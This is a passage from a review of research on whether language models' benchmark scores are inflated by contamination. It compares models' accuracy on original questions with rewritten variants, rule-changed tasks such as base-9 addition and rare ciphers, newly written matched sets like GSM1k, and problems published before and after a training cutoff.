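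Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when asked to explain its steps in reworded or more structured prose, but not when asked to write a short Python program that left the arithmetic to the computer. Its gap therefore seems to come largely from arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics, the size of the numbers explained little of the gap, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. But both gaps disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt had a different format, so sensitivity to format may also explain them.

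Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the problem of arithmetic, and found that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium could add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. In the solutions written by Gemma2-9b-it, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with a gap of 7.9. Arithmetic errors may lower weaker models' accuracy more. Ivanova and colleagues estimated from simple addition tests that the larger numbers in the toy problem's template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points, but Llama3-8b-instruct's by only 0.8.

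The original finding holds up only for some small open models from 2023 and 2024, which score modestly lower on the variants. Contamination may explain part of this decline. GPT-4o, the best model in the first study, had practically no gap, but its scores were near 95%, which left little room for one.

### Extra conditions and irrelevant sentences

GSM-Symbolic is best known for two other tests, which change the task itself. In the first, Mirzadeh and colleagues added conditions to the problem. For example, they added a second price cut to a question about the price of a phone call, and then a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. These problems take more steps, so an uncontaminated model would also do worse on them.

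In its second test, GSM-Symbolic added an irrelevant sentence to each problem. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on such questions, and even o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. GSM-Symbolic concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

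*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting sentences for 945 problems. At first, scores fell about as much as in the original study, but many of the sentences were ambiguous. One added that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the sentences as irrelevant, and on those questions scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

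The rerun used 117 questions, so it could have missed a drop of a few points, but not a 30-point drop. It is less certain that the filter was fair, because a language model may discard the very sentences that confuse language models. Claude Opus, the other judge model, kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Neither the original test nor the rerun provides much evidence about contamination, since both compare variants with and without a distraction, not published questions with new ones.

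### Functional variants of MATH

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to harder mathematics. MATH is a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions, with five levels of difficulty and 5,000 test questions. The paper rewrites 2,060 of these questions as small programs. Each program has one function that draws new values, one that writes the question and one that calculates the answer.

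One original problem is to find the probability that the two Es are not next to each other in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN. For a string of L letters with two Es, the answer is (L − 2)/L, so for SIXTEEN it is 5/7. The program replaces the word with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains two Es. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three variants. It may have memorised 5/7, but it may also have miscounted the letters in an unfamiliar string.

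The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the model correctly answered the original and all three variants. They defined the "reasoning gap" as a percentage of the original score:

Reasoning gap = 100 × (original accuracy − accuracy on all four versions)/original accuracy

The reasoning gaps ranged from 58% to 80%. GPT-4 had the smallest, scoring 26.0% on the originals and 10.8% on all four versions, a difference of 15 percentage points.

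This measure can produce a large reasoning gap without contamination. If a clean model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version of a problem, it will solve all four versions only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which gives a reasoning gap of 49%. The measure also can't be negative, because a model loses credit if it solves the original and fails a variant, but gains none if it fails the original and solves the variants. Srivastava and colleagues report that a single variant already produced most of the reasoning gap, so requiring three correct variants explains only a little of it.

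The variants could also be much harder than the originals. In one original, two spinners have small numbers on their sections, and the task is to find the probability that their product is an even two-digit number. The published program can generate variants about products of up to ten digits. It can also list extra numbers for the first spinner while still describing it as having four sections. GPT-4 replied that each of the three variants it was given had no solution. The researchers took this as evidence that its success on the original was spurious, but at least some variants of this problem may have been faulty.

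Finally, the models were not prompted to write out their reasoning. That makes calculating with unfamiliar numbers especially difficult, and Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to narrow the gaps.

### Remembered answers and misused methods

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, let models reason step by step and found much smaller gaps on variants of this kind. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. The original method still solves the simple version. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method. Both have a new answer, and a second person checked each one.

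A model that has memorised only the answer should fail both versions. A model that has memorised the method and applies it without checking whether it fits should solve the simple version but fail the hard one.

Of the problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers may use to train models, and 115 came from its test set, which they should not. Comparing the two groups provides a control. The same people changed both by the same rules, so any added difficulty should be similar, but models are much more likely to have trained on the training-set problems.

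| Model | Gap on simple versions, training problems | Gap on simple versions, test problems | Gap on hard versions, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 25.0 | −2.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −1.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.9 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.9 | −3.5 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 0.6 | −0.9 | 15.4 |
| o1-mini | 0.6 | −2.6 | 15.8 |

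*Gaps are in percentage points, calculated from the scores in* *MATH-Perturb*.

Across the study's 18 models, the average gap on the simple versions was 4.2 points for training problems and 0.1 for test problems. Without MetaMath-13B, an extreme case, the averages are 3.0 and 0.3. This difference between training and test problems is some of the better evidence that changing the numbers can reveal exposure to the originals. The small gap on test problems also suggests that memorised answers did little to inflate these models' scores on the MATH test problems. But the figures for single models are noisy, since one test problem is worth 0.9 points.

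Every model did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, but the lower scores alone don't prove that the models relied on memory, because the hard versions really are harder. Huang and colleagues therefore examined the incorrect solutions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

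In another case, the original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the correct solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both instead of only the smaller. Its prompt didn't ask for all the solutions, so this mistake is stronger evidence of exposure to the original problem than an ordinary calculation error would be.

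From a sample of 20 errors, the researchers estimated that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough and depend on their judgement. Models seldom just repeated the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on the hard versions matched it.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, to see how knowing them would affect performance on the new versions. This helped nearly all models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Exposure to an original can therefore raise the score on a variant, so that the gap between the two scores understates inflation, or lower it, so that the gap overstates inflation.

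### Putnam-AXIOM and a deliberate leak

Models solve fewer problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, which leaves more room for a gap between scores on originals and variants. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 Putnam problems and uses programs to produce variants of 100 of them. One original problem is to find how many points in a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053, and for a variant with coordinates up to 4,680 it is 23,398. Both answers are five times the largest coordinate, minus two, so a model that has memorised the published solution only has to substitute the new number.

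Only 37 of the 100 problems had their numbers changed. The other 63 were given new variable names and some rewording but kept their answers, which makes them closer to rewrites that preserve meaning. The overall gap therefore mixes the effects of new numbers and new wording.

All 19 models did worse on the variants. OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored highest on the full benchmark (41.9%), lost 19.6 points according to the paper's abstract but 17% according to its results section. For ten of the other models, the 95% confidence intervals for the original and variant scores did not overlap. But these intervals come from five runs on the same 100 problems, so they do not measure how much the result would change with different problems.

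Gulati and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to simulate contamination. Its score on the 100 original problems rose from 23% to 80%, and its score on their variants rose from 12% to 33%, so the gap between the two scores grew from 11 points to 47. Variants would have revealed this contamination easily, but the 36-point growth in the gap understates the 57-point inflation of the original score, because contamination also raised the variant score by 21 points. Some of those 21 points may come from the 63 problems whose answers stayed the same, and some from methods that the model learned from the originals and could reuse with new numbers.

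## Changing the rules of a familiar task

The method that solves the original problem still solves most template variants. A counterfactual variant sets a familiar task under unfamiliar rules, so a method that works only under the usual rules also fails. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made counterfactual variants of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and music. Each variant keeps the general procedure but changes a usually unstated assumption, such as the use of base 10 in arithmetic. If the original and the variant are equally difficult, a model with a general ability to do the task should do about equally well on both.

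### Addition in base 9

In ordinary arithmetic, which uses base 10, a column that reaches ten carries one to the next column. In base 9 there is no digit 9, and a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. The rest of the procedure is the same, as the sum 35 + 47 shows:

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand column | 5 + 7 makes one ten and 2, so write 2 and carry 1 | 5 + 7 makes one nine and 3, so write 3 and carry 1 |
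| Add the left-hand column | 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8 | 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8 |
| Answer | 82 | 83 |

Wu and colleagues gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. When the prompt told it to think step by step, GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Without that instruction, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9.

For the unfamiliar bases, the researchers used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Every base-9 sum therefore involved a carry, while some of the base-10 sums did not. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because a model that gets 98% of base-10 sums right makes few mistakes with carrying.

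### Checking that the model understood the rule

GPT-4 might have overlooked the instruction and added in base 10, getting every base-9 sum wrong. The gap would then show only that it had missed the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore included a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model still counting in base 10 will answer 19. Half of the 200 questions required a carry and half did not, so a model could not pass by always carrying.

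GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9. If it misunderstood the rule about one time in ten, that would explain only about 10 points of the 59.6-point gap.

Other results are harder to interpret once the check is considered. In one programming task, the model had to work out what a program would output if Python numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-3.5's score fell from 54.0% to 10.6%, but it passed only 25.9% of the checks, which were as simple as picking out one letter of a short string. It had mostly failed to adopt the new rule, so the drop in its score reveals little about how well it can program under that rule. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that picking out the letter is itself a small programming task, so a model might understand the rule and still fail the check.

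### Gaps across tasks

GPT-4 did worse under the changed rules in each of these tasks, although it passed at least 90% of the checks:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Gap (points) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions rotated by 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
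| Working out a program's output | Lists numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Melody in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 94.3 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |

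*GPT-4's scores with step-by-step prompts, from Wu and colleagues. Gaps are calculated from the scores.*

GPT-4's score on the altered chess task was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it could hardly judge the altered game. The melody gap is much less certain than most of the others because the researchers asked only 56 questions in the usual key.

GPT-4 also scored higher when the changed rule was a more common one. It got 74.0% of sums right in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 16 had the highest score of the four, although it might seem the hardest because it needs six extra digits and is the furthest from base 10. Likewise, GPT-4 located objects correctly in 71% of rooms when north and south were swapped, as in some graphics software, but in only 24% when the directions were rotated.

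Difficulty may still account for part of the gaps. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. A musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may also first recall the tune in its usual key and then convert the note, which adds a step.

The result most relevant to contamination comes from HumanEval, the public programming benchmark. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for its 164 problems, again with lists numbered from 1. On the 53 problems whose published solution fails under the new rule, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The scores for the full benchmark imply that it also fell on the other 111, from about 90% to 81%. A model that merely reproduced the published solutions would have scored zero on the 53 problems and lost nothing on the other 111. GPT-4 was evidently doing more than reciting, but the new rule lowered its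 score even where the usual solution would still have worked.

### Common and rare ciphers

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used these ciphers to test whether models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty.

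They first counted examples of each shift in C4, a large collection of web text. The most common were 1, which people often use to explain the idea, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. They then encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each shift and asked GPT-4 to decode them, using a prompt that named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift. With a shift of 2 it decoded only 2%, and difficulty can hardly explain why it did so much better with 1 and 3.

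A sorting test gave a similar result. GPT-4 correctly put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so reversing an order is not especially hard in itself.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposed shift ciphers as a benchmark that resists contamination, because anyone can generate unlimited new texts. Musawi and Lu asked models to encode and decode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words.

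| GPT-4o's accuracy (%) | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 82 | 40 | 34 |
| Nonsense words | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The common shift gave GPT-4o an advantage only on English words. Musawi and Lu suggest that it had memorised what ordinary words look like in the common cipher, and they attribute the gaps to contamination. Another possibility is that GPT-4o can correct mistakes when decoding English by guessing the intended word, which it can't do with nonsense. But guessing doesn't help with encoding, where the output looks like gibberish either way, and GPT-4o still did better on English. With a shift of 3, it correctly encoded 64% of the English texts and only 4% of the nonsense texts. With shifts of 6 and 9, it encoded none of the English texts correctly. Each figure is based on only 25 texts, but the results are consistent with GPT-4o having memorised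 encoded words.

GPT-4o could also state the rule. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table showing which letter replaces which, it gave a correct one for every shift. Yet with the same prompt, it got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6.

### From familiarity to contamination

Musawi and Lu use "contamination" broadly, to include a model's exposure to many other texts in the same cipher, but their newly generated nonsense texts had almost certainly never appeared in the training data. The rare-shift gap in McCoy and colleagues' tests could also have arisen without any of their encoded sentences having leaked.

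The same is true of arithmetic. Base-10 sums are far more common than base-9 sums in any large collection of text, so a model would get much more practice in base 10 even if its developer removed every known benchmark from the training data. Of the three parts of a gap, this is a difference in difficulty. The extra practice resembles training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish from contamination.

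There are only 8,100 possible two-digit additions, so GPT-4 may well have seen nearly all of them and memorised the answers. But Wu and colleagues also tested four-digit addition, which has 81 million possible sums, and GPT-4 still got 83.4% right in base 10, against 14.6% in base 9. It can hardly have memorised most of those answers, so it had probably learned a procedure that works in base 10 and transfers poorly to base 9. A model with real skill can therefore show a large gap if that skill is tied to familiar conditions.

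Counterfactual variants could provide evidence of contamination if researchers made the same change to public and unseen problems, as they do in rewording tests. If numbering lists from 1 lowered a model's score by 40 points on HumanEval but by only 25 on new problems of the same kind, the extra 15-point drop would suggest that the model had relied on leaked solutions.

### Would people do better?

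People also make more mistakes under unfamiliar rules. Most adults would add more slowly and less accurately in base 9, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand addition. Wu and colleagues reply that people might do worse under time pressure, but not necessarily with enough time to reason and revise. They also argue that models don't need to imitate people, and that an ideal system should be able to apply a general idea of addition in any base.

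Wu and colleagues' claim about people is a hypothesis, and they concede that their models may not have had enough room to work through the tasks either. When they put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Its score in base 10 was 99.9%, so the gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. They stress that a gap remained, and they doubt that a better prompt would close it completely.

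In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers. It scored zero on most shifts with a standard prompt, but averaged 32% when prompted to work through the letters step by step. Its performance was nearly perfect when it worked with numbers instead of letters. The early gaps therefore show what GPT-4 did by default, not that it could not apply the rule. In contamination tests too, the size of a gap may depend as much on the prompt as on the training data.

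### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Reasoning models have something like the extra time that Wu and colleagues had in mind for people. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters only 3% of the time. For o1-preview, the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

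Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference between the common and rare versions of a task, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview again did substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the sentences were improbable. Even where the scores were nearly identical, it sometimes produced far more reasoning text for the rare version. Familiarity still mattered, but it affected the amount of reasoning more than the accuracy.

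A later model has come close to a perfect score on ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 25 seven-letter words for each of the 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini decoded 98.4% of the words, all but 10 of 625. Even if all 10 errors fell on the 22 rarer shifts, the gap between common and rare shifts would be less than 2 points. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 79.5%. However, these were single, common words, which are much easier to decode than the sentences on which GPT-4 had failed. With a different prompt, o3-mini scored only 24.6%, mainly because it put its answers in the wrong format. A careless researcher could mistake this for a failure to decode.

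Training for reasoning does not always have this effect. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On problems with rules that contradicted what the models had learned, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Familiarity also affects recent large models when they do little reasoning. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) kept the rules of chess the same and varied how familiar the positions were. It used 500 positions common in master games, 500 reached after ten random moves by each player, and 500 with pieces placed at random. At their lowest reasoning settings, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all chose worse moves and made more illegal ones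 as the positions became less familiar. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play but did not remove the trend. Some of the trend may reflect difficulty, because random placement can put the player whose turn it is in check, which leaves few legal moves.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took 80 problems that the best models solved every time in Python and JavaScript, and asked for solutions in five deliberately awkward languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Depending on the language, the best score was between 0% and 11%, even for models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GitHub, a code-sharing site, has at least 340 times as many projects labelled as Python as for any of these languages. But the languages are also much harder to write in, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

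In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, models worked as coding agents on four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5, an open model, solved only 11.3%. In Brainfuck and one other language, the two strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the code.

The agents had turned an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one. Wu and colleagues had warned that models might do this with some counterfactual variants. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, for example, a model can swap the words back and recall the original answer. A contaminated model could likewise recall a leaked Python solution and translate it into Brainfuck. It would then score well under both sets of rules, and the small gap between the scores would hide the contamination.

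## Newly written questions of the same kind

Rewrites, template variants and counterfactual variants all start from the original questions, so a model trained on the originals may have an advantage on the variants too. In Gulati and colleagues' deliberate leak of Putnam problems, training on the originals also raised the score on their variants by 21 points, which made the gap between the two scores understate the inflation. A memorised solution helps much less on a question written from scratch, so new questions of the same kind and difficulty can make a cleaner reference benchmark.

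But a new question has no direct counterpart in the original benchmark, so the new set has to match the benchmark as a whole, and nobody can be sure which features matter. Researchers also can't reduce noise by subtracting scores question by question.

### Rebuilding image tests

Researchers in image recognition faced this problem before language models became common. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that test whether a program can name what a picture shows. Developers had been tuning their programs against the same test images for almost ten years, so the scores might have depended on those images. Recht and colleagues took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and assembled 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

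Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the two scores followed a simple rule:

New accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A program that scored 70% on the original images would therefore lose 12.5 points, and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. The better programs were mostly newer and had benefited from more years of tuning, so excessive tuning should have made them lose more points than the weaker ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder.

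Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later corrected a bias in how the ImageNet images had been matched. The correction left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Imperfect matching had therefore produced a gap of about 8 points, even though the replication was careful.

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The best-known matched benchmark for language models is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data company Scale AI made it. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that number of steps, without help from a language model. In one of the new problems, someone who bought six shares at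 $40 each wants to make $24 by selling them. The solver has to find the selling price per share, which is 40 + 24/6 = $44.

The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any whose two answers differed. That left 1,419 problems, of which 1,375 passed a final quality check. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets of answers more similar in size. This avoided one of the main weaknesses of GSM-Symbolic, whose variants had larger numbers than the originals.

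To check that the new questions resembled the originals, Zhang, Da and colleagues then showed 19 people groups of five questions, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. In 1,205 attempts, people picked the new question 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time, so this is no clear evidence that people could tell the sets apart.

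In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems seemed no harder. But with so few people solving so few problems each, this check could easily have missed a modest difference.

The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have seen GSM8K because their training data predates it. Both models did about equally well on the two sets. But they are weak at arithmetic and solve few problems in either set, so their scores give little evidence about which set is harder.

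### Gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues tested leading open and commercial models between April and July 2024. The largest gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

If a model scores about 80% on each of two sets of 1,200 questions, the standard error of the gap between its scores is about 1.6 points. An 8-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. Small gaps are harder to attribute to chance when they run in the same direction across a whole family of models, although related models may share a weakness unrelated to contamination.

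Phi-2's gap was about 6 points, roughly half its 11.6-point gap on GSM-Symbolic's template variants. That fits the later finding that larger numbers caused much of its difficulty with the variants. Phi-2 still solved over half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Its GSM8K score may have been inflated, but most of it reflected real skill.

To find out whether memorisation could explain the gaps, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test questions. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text, given what came before it, and divided by the number of characters, c:

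(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. In the paper's abstract, 0.36 is the Spearman r² for this relationship, but in the main text it is the rank correlation itself (p = 0.03), which fits the other reported statistics better. If the main text is correct, differences in how the models rank on probability account for only about 13% of the differences in how they rank on gap size.

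Some models were clear exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Llemma, a mathematical model with published training data, assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap. Its developers had found a few GSM8K examples in that data, but these evidently did not inflate its score. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this passed on GSM8K's reasoning without its wording. They add that developers may have collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

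*Excess Separability* (2026) raises the possibility that GSM1k is harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody matched, or that models have become used to superficial features of GSM8K's style. It proposes training a program to distinguish the two sets using only such features. If the program does no better than guessing, the matching worked. Several Claude models did better on GSM1k, so a general difference in difficulty would not easily explain the published results, but an unmatched difference that affected only weaker models still could.

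### Why the strongest models had small gaps

The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that these models may have trained on GSM8K but reason well enough to solve new problems of the same kind, or that their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data.

The researchers lean towards better reasoning as the explanation because of Mistral Large. It was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data of its largest model alone. Mistral Large also had room to do better on GSM8K, since it solved 87.5% of the GSM1k problems on Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people checked the answers by hand. But this is only one model, and Mistral could have trained it on different data for other reasons.

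If the argument is right, a small gap is not evidence that the training data was clean, because memorised answers may have added little to the model's score. Contamination could also have raised both scores, since training on leaked questions can improve performance on unseen ones.

Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k once three open models of different origins scored 95% on it, or by June 2025 at the latest. When the company retired its leaderboard in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%, and Llama 3.1 405B was the only open model above 95%. Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset is now on Hugging Face with more than 1,000 entries, so the company appears to have kept its promise. However, the leaderboard's description still mentions only 50 public questions.

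The leaderboard gives scores only on GSM1k, so it does not show whether the gaps changed, and its newest models are from August 2024. GSM1k is also much less useful for testing later models now that it is public, because they may have trained on it too. Models that already solve 97% of the problems have almost no room for a gap.

### A stricter test of the match

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) use the term "retro-holdout" for a test set written after the original benchmark to match it. Machine-learning researchers normally set aside some data at random before training and use it for a final test. A retro-holdout is an attempt to create such a set years later, and Haimes, Wenner and colleagues accept one only if four statistical tests find no difference between it and the original.

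Haimes and colleagues tried this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false beliefs. They could not rebuild all of it, because its designers had filtered out many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. They therefore wrote new questions to match only the misconception questions that had not gone through this filter.

After training, BERT, a small language model, correctly told old questions from new ones 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People asked to pick the new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The two sets also passed a comparison of how similar their questions were in meaning. Three older models that TruthfulQA could not have influenced scored about the same on both sets.

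Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. For Davinci-002, one of the older models, the scores differed by 3.3 points with a margin of error of 8, so the new questions could have been several points harder or easier.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models and found gaps of up to 16 points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They attribute any significant gap to the public benchmark's influence on the models' development, which is too confident given that margin of error. They also compared these three gaps with results from an earlier test of whether models could reproduce a hidden TruthfulQA answer option word for word. Mistral 7B did so most often (15%) and GPT-3.5 least often (10%), the reverse of their order by gap size, though with only three models that could be chance.

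### Before and after a training cutoff

Writing a matched benchmark takes a lot of skilled work. An easier approach is to compare a model's performance on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The older questions act as the original benchmark and the newer ones as the reference.

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) did this with problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Both sites had been adding problems for more than a decade, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a cutoff of September 2021. The Codeforces set had 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

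Newer problems might be harder, so they did not rely on scores alone. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, which gives a rough idea of how many copies of the problem and its solutions a model might have seen. They then estimated, separately for older and newer problems, how the chance of passing a test case depended on this count and on the site's difficulty rating.

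Among Codeforces problems of equal difficulty from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions raised GPT-4's odds of success by 4.5%. For problems from after the cutoff, it made no detectable difference, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of −1.4% to +1.4%. This is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores, because if popular problems were just easier in some way that the difficulty rating missed, GPT-4 should have done better on them after the cutoff too. The finding about popular and obscure problems that Anwar and colleagues cite comes from this analysis.

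On Project Euler, the corresponding rise for older problems was 47.8%. The models solved none of the 70 or so newer problems, so Roberts and colleagues could not tell whether popularity still mattered. They acknowledge that something else may have changed around the time of the cutoff, and that the models' developers may have added some later data.

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared whole datasets instead of single problems. They tested 12 models, mostly on classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, and checked whether each model did better than always giving the most common answer. Models were significantly more likely to beat this baseline on datasets released before their training data was collected. On later datasets with no other sign of exposure, they rarely beat it by a significant margin.

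Li and Flanigan count any training examples of a task as "task contamination", so their result could come from training on other examples of the task as well as from leaked test questions. The comparison also uses few datasets. GPT-3.5, for example, was tested on 12 from before its cutoff and four from after it.

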